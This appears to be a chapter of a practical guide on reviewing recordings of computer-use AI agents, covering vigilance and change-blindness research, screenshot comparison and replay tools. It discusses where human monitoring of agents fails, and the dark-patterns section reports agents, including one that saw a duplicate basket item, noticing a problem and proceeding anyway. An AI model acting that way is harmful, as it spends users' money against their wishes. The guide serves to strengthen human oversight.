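| Type of run | Pictures to save | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, deletion or message outside the company | The minutes before the action and the rest of the run | Every run, on the same day |
| Error, new site or unexplained gap | Everything captured | Every run, by whoever maintains the agent |
| Ordinary run | Only if the run is in the random sample | 60 a day |
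| Payroll or personnel system | None by default | Action log first; pictures only for a specific, documented reason |

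## Watching an agent live or sitting through a full replay

Once an office has chosen which runs to check, the obvious method is to watch each one from beginning to end, live or as a replay. Either way, nothing goes wrong on the screen most of the time. A live viewer can stop a mistake before it happens but has to keep up with the agent, while someone watching a replay can pause and rewind but can't prevent mistakes. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, when radar operators spent hours searching their screens for signs of submarines.

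### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test that resembled the radar operators' work and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face, jumping once per second and taking 100 jumps to complete a circle. When it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance, the volunteer had to press a key. Each two-hour session had 12 double jumps per half-hour, spaced between 45 seconds and ten minutes apart.

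In the first half-hour, the volunteers missed 15.7 percent of the double jumps. They missed 25.8 percent in the second half-hour, 26.8 percent in the third and 28.0 percent in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Most of it happened between the first and second half-hours, and the volunteers still caught almost three quarters of the double jumps in the last.

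Mackworth also found that volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. A telephone call in the middle of the session, asking the volunteer to do even better, restored performance for a while. An office can copy the first method by having two reviewers swap between recordings and other work every half-hour.

### Why reviewers miss rare faults

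Even a fresh reviewer can miss faults simply because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to decide whether pictures resembling X-rays of luggage contained a tool among other, overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

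People who rarely find what they are looking for stop searching sooner, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Someone who has just seen 80 correct orders may likewise spend only a moment on the 81st confirmation page.

Part of the effect may come from hasty key presses. When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), most of the extra misses disappeared. But the effect also occurs among professionals doing their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When radiologists read only these 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12 percent of the cancers.

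Reviewers of an agent that fails in 1 percent of its runs are also looking for something rare. These miss rates come from still pictures, so they can't predict how many faults a reviewer will miss in a recording. But they suggest that a reviewer's score on a training set full of failures will overstate how well the reviewer catches faults in real runs.

Airport security services deal with the problem by inserting images of fictional weapons among the real X-rays and telling screeners whether they spotted them. An office can do the same by adding old recordings with known failures to the day's queue. This keeps reviewers used to finding failures and measures how many they miss. If a reviewer finds seven of ten planted failures, the office has a rough first estimate that its reviews catch 70% of failures. The planted failures have to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimate will be too high.

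### What studies of CCTV operators add

Monitoring closed-circuit television (CCTV) resembles watching an agent more than a clock test does. On CCTV, the scene keeps changing and suspicious behaviour often looks like normal behaviour.

*Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) compared 84 experienced infantry observers with 87 civilians. While the participants monitored a scene, something unexpected appeared in plain view in the area they were watching, and 66 percent did not notice it. When it was relevant to their task, 55 percent missed it, compared with 79 percent when it was irrelevant. The soldiers' experience did not make them more likely to notice it.

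Someone watching the door-seal order to check that the total stays under 40 euros could therefore miss a ticked newsletter box. A written checklist should help, because it makes checking extras, quantities and addresses part of the viewer's task.

In *Monitoring up to 16 Synthetic Television Pictures Showing a Great Deal of Movement* (1973), Tickner and Poulton found that observers missed more incidents as the number of pictures increased. An office with 200 15-minute runs in an eight-hour day has about six agents working at any moment, so one person watching them all live would need about six views on the screen.

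### Where the 20-minute rule comes from

Companies that sell video analysis software often claim that an operator's attention collapses after about 20 minutes. The claim goes back at least to *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools* (1999), a guide that Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the US Department of Justice. Green wrote that most people's attention falls well below acceptable levels after 20 minutes of watching monitors. She attributed this finding to experiments that Sandia had run about 20 years earlier, but did not report the number of participants or the detection rates.

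In a more precise version of the claim, operators miss up to 45 percent of activity after 12 minutes and up to 95 percent after 22 minutes. Researchers who repeat these figures often cite T. Ainsworth's *Buyer Beware* (2002), an article in the trade magazine *Security Oz*, rather than an experiment.

Published experiments support a weaker claim. Teichner reviewed earlier studies in *The Detection of a Simple Visual Signal as a Function of Time of Watch* (1974) and concluded that at least half of the eventual decline in detection happens in the first 15 minutes. Twenty minutes is therefore a reasonable time for a break. But the miss rate in Mackworth's test rose only from about 16 to 28 percent over two hours, far below 95 percent after 22 minutes.

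### Whether laboratory tests exaggerate the decline

Critics have long argued that we can learn little about real work from tests such as Mackworth's, because the volunteers have no stake in the result and cannot change the pace of a task that is dull by design. Hancock goes further in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), arguing that the decrement largely results from making people watch displays nobody would choose to watch. Donald, who studies CCTV operators, argues in *The Classification of Vigilance Tasks in the Real World* (2008) that surveillance doesn't fit the standard laboratory categories well.

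A large trial in breast screening supports the critics. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (2016), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had some second readers go through the batch in a different order from the first. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, changing the order should help, because the same women would no longer come late for both readers. Among about 1.2 million women, the readers found cancer in 0.88 percent with different orders and 0.87 percent with the same order, no meaningful difference.

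In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defend the laboratory findings. They point out that people find these tasks demanding as well as boring, and that blood flow in the brain declines along with detection. On this view, sustained effort causes the decline in detection, so better motivation alone will not remove it.

Each side's evidence fits a different way of reviewing an agent. Radiologists work through still images at their own pace and make a decision about each, much like someone stepping through screenshots. A live viewer can't control the agent's pace, has little to do and may wait hours for an error, which is closer to Mackworth's clock. The decline is therefore likely to be greater in live watching than in self-paced review, although none of these experiments involved computer-use agents.

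### People supervising OpenAI's Operator

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested people who were supervising an agent. They built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites. Each had a different dark pattern, a design that pushes users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data.

They first ran six agents on these sites without supervision. Operator did best, avoiding the dark pattern on 11 sites and stopping to ask the user on the other five. Some of the other agents noticed a problem but carried on. One based on Claude 3.7 saw a duplicate item in the shopping basket and went to checkout anyway.

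Then 22 people each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, in video-call sessions of about an hour. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns. The supervision imitated OpenAI's "watch mode", but participants saw recorded videos, with the agent's written plan beside its actions. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

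Averaged over the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when supervising. Almost all the supervisors' failures came from the five tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask during the first test:

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
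| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures the rates are higher in ten, equal in four and lower in two. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people. The fall from 40 to 25 percent for registration is consistent with 4 out of 10 people and 3 out of 12, so it could easily be chance.

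The improvement also doesn't show how much the supervisors contributed. The study compares a supervised agent with a person working alone, and Operator avoided most of the dark patterns without help. If Operator stopped at the same points in the videos as in the first test, many supervisors saw it stop and approved the harmful choice anyway.

Some of the supervisors' success came from caution. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and this counted as avoiding the dark pattern even if they had not noticed it. Every task contained a dark pattern, so a supervisor who skipped every task would have had a perfect score, and the study could not measure how often cautious supervisors would interrupt an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

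Supervising also had drawbacks. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66 percent of the supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One of them later returned to the site and realised that the agent had probably chosen a smaller bin bag than they would have bought. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the video, often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example by assuming that it had picked the cheapest product.

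Many participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms but wanted to make decisions about money themselves. One suggested that the agent present its top three choices and wait. That would also make supervision easier, because comparing three products takes less sustained attention than watching the agent search.

The test was easier than office work because the sessions were short and faults were common. Supervisors who watch for hours and see one bad run in a hundred may well do worse. On the other hand, the participants could not take over the browser, and a newer agent may avoid traps that Operator missed or had to ask about.

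### OpenAI's watch mode and its successors

OpenAI introduced watch mode with Operator in January 2025. On particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, users had to supervise the agent closely so they could catch mistakes. ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, also had a watch mode for certain sites. This mode paused the agent's work when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*.

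A pause like this stops the agent from continuing when the user is away, but it doesn't ensure that the user is paying attention, since someone can keep a browser tab active while thinking about something else. Watch mode does limit supervision to the sites where mistakes are most serious, which shortens the time a person has to concentrate.

OpenAI's newer products are designed for less continuous watching. ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours and operate desktop programs in the background, so a user who is doing something else can hardly watch the whole run. The user approves important actions, and OpenAI also offers companies an automatic review in which its models check important actions in connected tools before they happen.

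For agents on the user's own Mac, OpenAI recommends staying present when a task involves payments, passwords, or account, network, security or privacy settings, and cancelling the task if the agent starts working in the wrong window. The picture-in-picture view that OpenAI added in 2026 is large enough for noticing a wrong window, but may be too small for supervising sensitive tasks, where the user might need to check details such as a delivery address.

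### How long it takes to watch 200 runs

The time needed to watch every run is the number of runs multiplied by their average length, divided by the playback speed. The table assumes 200 runs a day and four hours of viewing per reviewer, who spends an eight-hour day alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work.

| Average run | Hours at normal speed | Reviewers | Hours at double speed | Reviewers |
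|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 5 | 8.3 | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 50 | 13 | 25 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 50 | 100 | 25 |

These hours do not include time spent writing notes, rewinding or checking the shop's order page. Double speed is possible only with a replay, because a live viewer has to wait while the agent thinks.

There is little direct evidence on how many errors people miss when they watch recordings at higher speeds. Murphy and colleagues found in *Learning in Double Time* (2022) that students understood recorded lectures about as well at double speed as at normal speed, but less well at two and a half times normal speed. This may not apply to recordings of agents, where no lecturer explains what matters and errors appear without warning.

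Surveillance footage is a closer comparison. In *Evaluation of Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (2012), Höferlin and colleagues tested four ways of speeding it up. Skipping frames worked reasonably well for both identifying objects and following their movement. That is encouraging for a reviewer who wants to see which page an agent opened, but neither task required reading a price or noticing a ticked box. Double speed also halves the time a reviewer has to read a brief message.

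A team with a fixed number of hours may find more failures by watching recordings at double speed, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose 5 percent of runs fail, each recording lasts 15 minutes, and a reviewer has five hours. At normal speed, the reviewer can watch 20 recordings and, recognising 80 percent of failures, finds 20 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.8 failures on average. At double speed, the reviewer can watch 40 recordings and, recognising only 60 percent, finds 40 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 1.2. The reviewer finds more failures at double speed as long as the share recognised falls by less than half.

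For a single important run, the lower speed is better because it gives the reviewer a better chance of seeing what went wrong. A team can measure how many more failures its reviewers miss at the higher speed by giving them recordings with known failures at both speeds. No reviewer should see the same recording twice.

### When live watching is worth the time

The only thing live watching offers that a replay can't is the chance to intervene. Suppose a harmful error happens with probability *p*, a watcher stops it with probability *s*, and stopping it avoids a loss *L* that nobody could recover later. Watching for *t* hours, at a cost of *w* per hour, is worthwhile if:

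*p* × *s* × *L* > *w* × *t*

Suppose the agent makes a harmful error in 1 percent of payments, a watcher stops 70 percent of these errors, and the watcher's time costs 30 euros an hour. Watching only the last two minutes before a payment costs 1 euro, which is worthwhile if an error would lose more than about 143 euros. Watching a whole 15-minute run costs 7.50 euros, which raises the threshold to about 1,070 euros. The threshold for the whole run may be even higher, because the watcher's attention could decline before the payment.

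The watcher also needs enough time to react. If an agent is deleting 300 emails one at a time, someone can stop it after the first few and restore those. A click on "Place order" takes effect almost at once, so the program has to pause before clicking. In the study of Operator, participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked for approval, such as before placing an order. A request that lists the product, quantity, total, delivery address and any extras gives the person specific details to check, unlike a bare "Continue?"

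Live watching therefore suits short steps that could cause serious harm and that a person can still interrupt, such as a large bank transfer, a message to all customers or a change to security settings. For the door seal, the employee could approve the order summary in half a minute and leave the rest to the agent. If the shop accepts returns, even that check may not be worth the time.

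## Comparing one screenshot with the next

Stepping through screenshots is quicker than watching a full replay, and the reviewer sets the pace. But screenshots show no movement. Suppose the checkout form for the door seal shows a quantity of 1 in one screenshot and 2 in the next. On a live screen, the reviewer might notice the digit change because the rest of the page would stay still. When the reviewer clicks from one screenshot to the next, the whole picture is replaced, so they have to remember the old digit to notice the change.

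Psychologists call the failure to notice such changes, even large ones, change blindness. *Change Blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) links it to limits on how much people can take in, retain and compare from one glance to the next. Rensink (2000) describes inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view because attention is elsewhere, as a separate line of research. A reviewer who looks at an empty newsletter box in one screenshot and a ticked one in the next without realising that it changed shows change blindness, whereas overlooking the ticked box in a single screenshot is inattentional blindness.

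### The flicker and film experiments

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated a photograph with a copy in which an object had disappeared, changed colour or moved. They continued until the viewer spotted the difference or a minute had passed. Each version appeared twice in a row, for about a quarter of a second each time, and a grey screen followed each appearance for 80 milliseconds. The researchers used 48 scenes and tested ten people in each experiment, all of whom knew that something would change.

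Five other people had described the scenes beforehand. Viewers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to something most of the five had mentioned, and 10.9 seconds if none had. Some changes took about 50 seconds to find. Without the grey screens, viewers took 0.9 seconds on average.

A sudden change normally produces a movement-like signal that draws attention to it. The grey screen hides that signal by making the whole display change at once, so viewers have to search the scene object by object. Showing each picture for longer made no significant difference, which suggests that viewers' main problem was not a lack of time to memorise it. Viewers were much faster when the changing object was named in advance, and a checklist of things to compare should help a reviewer in the same way.

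Other movement on the screen can also hide a change. *Change blindness* (Simons and Levin, 1997) describes an experiment in which patches of dots flashed onto a picture at the moment it changed. The dots did not cover the change, but viewers still needed time and effort to find it.

In *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures* (1997), Levin and Simons showed viewers short films of one person doing something simple, such as getting up to answer a telephone. When the camera angle changed, a different actor finished the action. Two thirds of the 40 viewers did not notice. Viewers who knew to look for such swaps had little trouble finding them.

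Simons and Levin suggest that people retain the gist of a scene and assume that the details have stayed the same. When the quantity on the checkout form for a door seal changes from 1 to 2, the gist of the page stays the same, so a reviewer relying on it has no reason to look again.

### How many changes people expect to notice

People often expect to notice changes that they would miss. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) cites a 2000 study in which participants predicted 83 percent success at noticing changes that only 11 percent of actual viewers noticed.

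Beck and her co-authors then tested whether it matters if people are looking for a change. Students saw a picture of a room or a table, a white screen for a fifth of a second, and the same picture with one object replaced by another. One group knew to look for a change and saw the first picture for two seconds. The other group was searching the picture for a pair of glasses that wasn't there. These students could take as long as they liked, but they noticed fewer changes:

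| Objects in the picture | Noticed by students looking for a change | Noticed by students looking for glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

Across the three sizes, 38 percent of the students looking for glasses noticed the change. When other students were asked to predict how they would do without a warning, 83 percent expected to notice most of the changes. Predictions were about right for people who knew to look for a change.

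A reviewer checking the delivery address is in much the same position as the students looking for glasses. If the reviewer later says "I would have noticed a different quantity", that is poor evidence that the quantity stayed the same.

### Studies on computer displays

Photographs of rooms differ from the screens people use at work, so several researchers have tested people on work displays. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) used a simulated naval combat display with only eight important objects. Participants had to pick out the object that had changed. In nearly a third of the trials, they needed at least two attempts. In 15 percent, they picked three wrong objects, and their picks after that were no better than chance.

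Beck and her co-authors also cite a 2004 review by Varakin, Levin and Fidler of failures to notice what is in view. As one example, the review attributes the 1992 crash of an Airbus near Strasbourg to the pilot's failure to notice a mode change shown on the flight computer. The crash shows how serious the consequences of a missed change can be, but a single accident isn't evidence of how often people miss changes.

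Changes are harder to notice when several happen at once. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, participants watched a military map for icons that appeared or disappeared. They detected 79.6 percent of changes that happened alone and 69.3 percent of those that happened with two others. They caught all three only 37 percent of the time. If they had detected each change independently, they would have caught all three about 33 percent of the time (0.693³), so noticing one change did little to help them notice the rest. They were also better at noticing when an icon appeared than when one disappeared. On a web page, a reviewer may likewise notice a new pop-up more easily than a missing "Free returns" line.

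Looking away makes changes on a screen harder to notice. Paula Durlach of the US Army Research Institute reports that people detected fewer than half of the icon changes that coincided with the end of another task. She recommends a tool that lists what changed during an interruption.

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) tested ways of showing people what changed on a screen during an interruption. The 35 participants watched about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display and reported important changes, such as a sudden drop in altitude. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session while the aircraft kept moving. One group had no aid. Two groups could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed, one with markers on the changed aircraft and one without. A fourth group had markers but no replay, and a fifth had a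 table listing each change with its time, the aircraft's number and a short description.

Participants with the table missed no changes and responded 57 percent faster than those with no aid. Plain replay slowed people down, and they reported only half of the changes that had happened during interruptions. They still used it more than 30 times per session and showed no sign of stopping. People with markers alone missed few changes but made the most errors, because they could see which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how.

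The researchers were testing their own invention, and the simulation knew about every change, whereas a program reading screenshots would not. The replay also took time during a live task, which matters less when reviewing a finished run. But the errors with markers alone suggest that a review tool that draws a red box around part of a page should also show the old and new values beside it.

Results for web pages are less dramatic. Syntagm, a design consultancy, notes that clicking a link resembles the flicker experiment, because a blank moment separates the old page from the new one. Head (2015) tested the idea in a mock web application for a master's paper. People did worst when a half-second flicker accompanied the change. But they detected instant changes only 5 percent more often than changes that came with an ordinary page load, and responded only 0.1 seconds faster. *Change Blindness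 When Viewing Web Pages*, which used the flicker method with 20 participants, found that people detected changes more easily on the left of a page than on the right.

### How reviewing screenshots differs from the experiments

None of these experiments used screenshots from a computer-use agent, so an office can't use their miss rates to predict how many changes its own reviewers will miss. But reviewing a sequence of screenshots does resemble the experiments in some ways. The viewer program may show a blank screen or a loading symbol between screenshots, and even when it doesn't, a new page changes almost everything at once. Several changes, such as a new total, an opened menu and a different advert, often draw the reviewer's attention at the same time.

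The change that matters in a screenshot may also be much smaller than the changes in the flicker experiment. The changes that nobody had mentioned in that experiment covered about 4.5 percent of the picture on average. A digit 12 pixels wide and 18 high covers about 0.02 percent of a 1280×720 screenshot, about 200 times less.

The participants in the film and aircraft experiments had to keep up with events, but a reviewer can go back to the previous screenshot, enlarge it and read the action log. The reviewer also knows what the employee asked for. These advantages help only if the reviewer suspects a change or routinely compares screenshots.

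### Side-by-side views and rapid alternation

With two screenshots side by side, the reviewer doesn't have to remember the first one. This works best when the program crops both to the same part of the page and keeps them aligned, so that zooming in on the quantity in one also enlarges it in the other. The reviewer still has to look back and forth and can easily compare the addresses and totals but skip the quantity.

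Rapid alternation shows the two screenshots one after the other in exactly the same place, perhaps twice a second, with no blank between them. Whatever is the same in both appears to stay still, while a changed digit flickers. Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930 by alternating photographs of the same stars. In the flicker experiment, people took an average of 0.9 seconds to find the change when there were no grey screens, which suggests how well the method can work when only one thing changes.

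The viewer has to load both screenshots in advance, because a fade or a loading symbol would bring back the problem. A simple test is to alternate two copies of the same screenshot. Any flicker comes from the viewer.

Alternating two frames can also reveal slow changes. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, found that people can miss a gradual change even when nothing interrupts their view. If a warning fades away over several seconds in a screen recording, for example, alternating a frame from before the fade with one from after it makes the change sudden.

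Both methods fail after scrolling unless the program first corrects for it. If the agent scrolls down by 400 pixels, every line of the form appears 400 pixels higher in the second screenshot. The program can find a heading that appears in both screenshots and shift one screenshot until the headings line up. But many shops keep a menu fixed at the top of the window, so no single shift aligns everything. In that case, it is better to crop out the menu and align only the form. If the quantity has scrolled out of view, the program cannot compare it and should report that.

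### Highlighting differences, and the changed quantity

In difference highlighting, a program compares each pixel in one screenshot with the pixel in the same position in the other, marks those whose colour differs by more than a set amount, and draws boxes around the marked areas. Almost every pair of screenshots differs somewhere, so a team may add a filter that skips any pair in which less than, say, 1 percent of the pixels changed.

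Suppose the agent tries to scroll up the checkout form while its pointer is over the active quantity field. In some browsers, this raises the quantity from 1 to 2 instead of moving the page. The action log lists a scroll but no typing. The seal costs 31.50 euros and delivery 4.90 euros, so the total rises from 36.40 to 67.90 euros, over the 40-euro limit.

The digit occupies 12 × 18 = 216 pixels, and the screenshot has 1280 × 720 = 921,600:

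216 / 921,600 ≈ 0.00023, or about 0.02%

The real share is lower, because some of the pixels around the digit stay white. A 1 percent filter allows 9,216 pixels to change, which is enough for 42 digits of this size. If the shop also updates the item price and the total, seven digits change in all, and the filter still skips the pair. A program that used the same filter to choose keyframes could discard the only screenshot that shows the mistake.

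| Difference between the screenshots | Pixels affected, at most | Share of the screenshot | 1% filter | Comparison of form values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity changes from 1 to 2 | 216 | 0.02% | Skips the pair | Reports it |
| Quantity, item price and total change | 1,512 | 0.16% | Skips the pair | Reports all three, if it reads the prices too |
| Pointer moves, 12×18 pixels at each position | 432 | 0.05% | Skips the pair | Reports nothing |
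| A 300×250 advert changes | 75,000 | 8.1% | Keeps the pair | Reports nothing |

The filter therefore keeps a pair of screenshots when a new advert appears but skips a pair that shows a wrong order. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 percent would not help, because the filter would then also keep pairs in which only the pointer moved.

A layout shift is worse than an advert. If a cookie notice loads late and pushes the form down by 40 pixels, the program compares each line of text with whatever was previously in its new position, and highlights much of the page. The changed digit is highlighted too, but the highlighting no longer helps anyone find it.

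A team can tell the program to ignore adverts. It is safer to get each advert's position from the browser for every screenshot than to use fixed coordinates, which are as unreliable here as they are for masking. If the page layout shifts, a program using fixed coordinates may ignore part of the order form instead.

The program can also measure changes within each field rather than across the whole screenshot. In a quantity box of 60×30 pixels, the same digit covers 12 percent of the area and passes a 1 percent filter. The program needs the box's position in each screenshot, which it can often get from the DOM or the accessibility tree. If it has access to either, it can usually read the value directly instead of comparing pixels.

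### Comparing the values in a form

To compare values, a program saves the name and contents of every field at each step. It then matches the fields by name and lists those whose contents differ. For the door seal, the list might read:

- Quantity: 1 → 2
- Total: 36.40 → 67.90 euros

Adverts, pointer movements and layout shifts don't affect this list, because the program doesn't compare positions. Like the table in the aircraft experiment, the list shows the reviewer what changed and how. The reviewer can then open the two screenshots to see what else was on the page.

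The comparison depends on matching elements correctly. Some shops rebuild the form after every change and give its elements new IDs, so a program that matches by ID may report that one field disappeared and another appeared. Matching by name avoids this, but a basket with two products may contain two fields called "Quantity", so the program also needs each product's part number.

Masking can hide the change. If the recorder replaces every character in a field with an asterisk, 1 and 2 both become a single asterisk. The total might still show the change, because shops usually display totals as ordinary text.

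Comparing all the text on a page catches changes to such totals, and to prices and warnings outside the form, but it also picks up countdown timers, recommended products and the wording of adverts. Checking only a short list of items, such as quantity, total, address and extras, keeps the report readable but misses changes to anything else.

If the only record is screenshots and recognition software has extracted their text, a misread digit can produce a false difference or hide a real one. The reviewer should therefore check each reported difference against the enlarged screenshots.

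Comparing one screenshot with the next can reveal only changes. If a seal left over from last week in the basket makes the quantity 2 in every screenshot of the checkout form, the program will catch the error only by comparing that quantity with the one the employee asked for.

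## Finding the decisive moments in a long recording

Comparing every screenshot with the next is practical for the six rounds of the door-seal order, but a run of 300 steps has about 300 pairs. At 20 seconds a pair, comparing them takes 100 minutes, which may be longer than the run itself. Many of those steps are scrolls, waits and visits to pages the agent soon left. The outcome usually depends on a few moments, such as choosing a product or clicking to pay for it, so a reviewer needs a way to reach them without watching everything in between.

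### Timelines and jumps

An ordinary video player offers little more than a progress bar. If the bar is 1,000 pixels wide and the recording lasts an hour, each pixel covers 3.6 seconds, so a reviewer who drags the handle skips most of the frames. Matejka, Grossman and Fitzmaurice (*Swift*, 2012) found in experiments with online video that even a very small delay between moving the handle and seeing the picture made scenes significantly harder to find. They reduced the delay by showing a small, low-resolution copy of the video during the search. In large videos, the frames still flashed past too quickly to understand, so the same researchers' *Swifter* (2013) shows several neighbouring frames at once and lets the viewer pick one. They report that it outperformed the other methods by up to 48 percent in a test of locating scenes.

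Recordings of agents are easier to search than films because software has usually logged what happened and when. Steel's *Timeline and exports* describes a viewer that marks each activity on the progress bar, so busy stretches and pauses stand out. A list beside the video shows each activity's type, the name of the button or field, the page's address and the time. Clicking a row jumps the video to that moment. The viewer combines a burst of typing into one row and marks idle periods, which Warp's software would cut.

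A jump to an action in the recording should land just before it, since a frame taken during a click may already show the result. The trace viewer in Playwright, a tool for testing websites, avoids this by giving each action a "Before" and an "After" tab. According to Playwright's *Trace viewer*, a slider also lets the user select a stretch of time and see only the actions and messages from that period.

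### Dividing the run into parts

Three hundred markers are still too many to check one by one, so most viewers group them by web page. This works well in an online shop where search results, products and the checkout have separate addresses. It helps less when a whole checkout happens at one address, or when the agent works in a desktop program. The reviewer then needs the markers grouped by subtask, such as one group per product ordered, and a person or a language model has to decide where each subtask begins.

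*Chronicle* (Grossman, Matejka and Fitzmaurice, 2010) solved a similar problem for people editing pictures. The system, which is unrelated to OpenAI's product of the same name, recorded the screen and logged every edit and setting in Paint.NET. It showed the history as at most seven entries, each with a thumbnail from before and after. It first divided the history where the user had saved the file, because people tend to save after finishing a coherent piece of work. If there were too few saves, it used the longest pauses. Opening an entry divided it into up to seven smaller ones. Three levels give up to 7³ = 343 entries, so a reviewer could reach any step of a 300-step run in about three clicks if the parts were of similar size.

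For an agent, submitting a form is probably the closest equivalent to saving a file. Pauses are a less reliable guide because the agent may pause mid-subtask while the model chooses its next action.

Users of Chronicle could also select an area of the picture and list only the edits that had changed it. A reviewer could use the same feature to list every step that changed a quantity field. After about 35 minutes of introduction, eight people experienced in image editing answered five questions about a history of just over two hours, such as which font size the editor had used. Average times ranged from 22 to 54 seconds per question. Grossman and colleagues did not compare these times with those for an ordinary video player. Each question also told the participants what to look for, so a reviewer looking for an unknown mistake has a harder task.

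### Replay in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

When a browser session in AgentCore has ended, a reviewer can open its replay in Amazon's web console. AWS describes a player with a timeline, a panel that lists every page visited with its time range, and five tabs of recorded data:

| Tab | Contents | Use for the door-seal order |
|---|---|---|
| User Actions | Each interaction with its time, method and details | Find the click on "Place order" |
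| Page DOM | The structure and HTML code of each page | Look for the part number or a hidden product code |
| Console Logs | The browser's messages and errors | See whether a script on the checkout page failed |
| CDP Events | Events from Chrome's control interface, with parameters and results | See what the agent's software asked the browser to do |
| Network Events | Requests, responses, status codes and timing | See whether the shop's server accepted the order |

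Clicking a page or an action moves the replay to that moment. A reviewer might see in the pages panel that the agent spent four minutes on the checkout page and 20 seconds on each of the others, and go to the checkout first. The reviewer can then find the click on "Place order" in the action list and use the click's timestamp to find the matching network request.

The logs can show why something failed when the picture shows only that it did. In an example from Playwright's documentation for agents, a shop's page shows that the payment has failed, and the console shows that the card's expiry date is missing. But an order for the wrong part would normally produce no error.

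AWS also publishes a sample viewer, described in *Session replay programmatic examples*, that customers can run or adapt. The viewer marks form entries, clicks and page changes on the timeline, lists pages with their addresses and durations in a table, and shows the console and network logs for each page interaction. It displays an error if files are missing from the storage bucket, since a reviewer might otherwise mistake an incomplete recording for a short run.

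The player that AWS calls a video player presumably rebuilds the page from the DOM, because the data AWS lists are page changes and events. Its pictures may therefore have the same gaps as those of other DOM replays.

### Replay in BrowserOS neo

BrowserOS neo starts with an audit page that lists every session with its duration and number of actions. A reviewer can search the list or filter it by agent, website or status. A session is marked "Done" if it finished cleanly and "Failed" if something caused an error, so one that completed an order for the wrong part would probably be marked "Done".

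Opening a session shows the agent's steps in order, with the details of each browser request, the result and, for most steps, a screenshot. A separate button starts the replay, which plays the rebuilt page beside a synchronized list of actions. Clicking an action skips to that point. The recorder doesn't capture pointer movements, so the reviewer has to rely on the listed request to see what the agent clicked.

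If the agent used several tabs, each has its own recording with its own starting time. Suppose the shop's tab opened at 14:00:00, a second tab with the office's parts list opened at 14:03:20, and each recording began when its tab opened. An event 40 seconds into the second recording happened four minutes into the first. A reviewer who sets both recordings to 0:40 would compare moments 200 seconds apart, and might conclude that the agent checked the list before ordering when it checked afterward. Browserbase avoids this by putting all tabs on a common timeline. In BrowserOS neo, it makes sense to write down when each tab opened before comparing the recordings.

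AgentCore helps more with technical failures because it includes the network requests. BrowserOS neo makes it easier to follow what the agent did because it shows the request, its result and a screenshot together. Neither company's documentation contains measurements of how often reviewers find errors with these tools.

### An algorithm for choosing keyframes

Reviewers can use a timeline to move around a recording, but they still have to decide where to stop. Software can suggest keyframes. *OPENCUA* describes software that used fixed rules to reduce recordings of demonstrations, with thousands of mouse and keyboard signals, to an average of 18.6 steps. It kept only the start and end of a mouse movement that led to a click or drag, added up scrolls in the same direction, and joined consecutive key presses into text. It then matched each action with a frame from just before it and added one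 frame at the end.

An office can extend this method for reviewing agents:

1. List the actions from the action log, including shell commands and direct requests to services.
2. Merge keystrokes in the same field into one entry, and merge scrolls in the same direction.
3. Take the last frame before each action.
4. Take the first settled frame after it. If the next action starts from the same screen, one picture can serve for both.
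5. Rank the actions by consequence. Payments, deletions and outgoing messages come first, followed by the choices that determined them, then errors and repeated attempts.
6. Open the pictures for the highest-ranked actions, and go further down the list if time allows.

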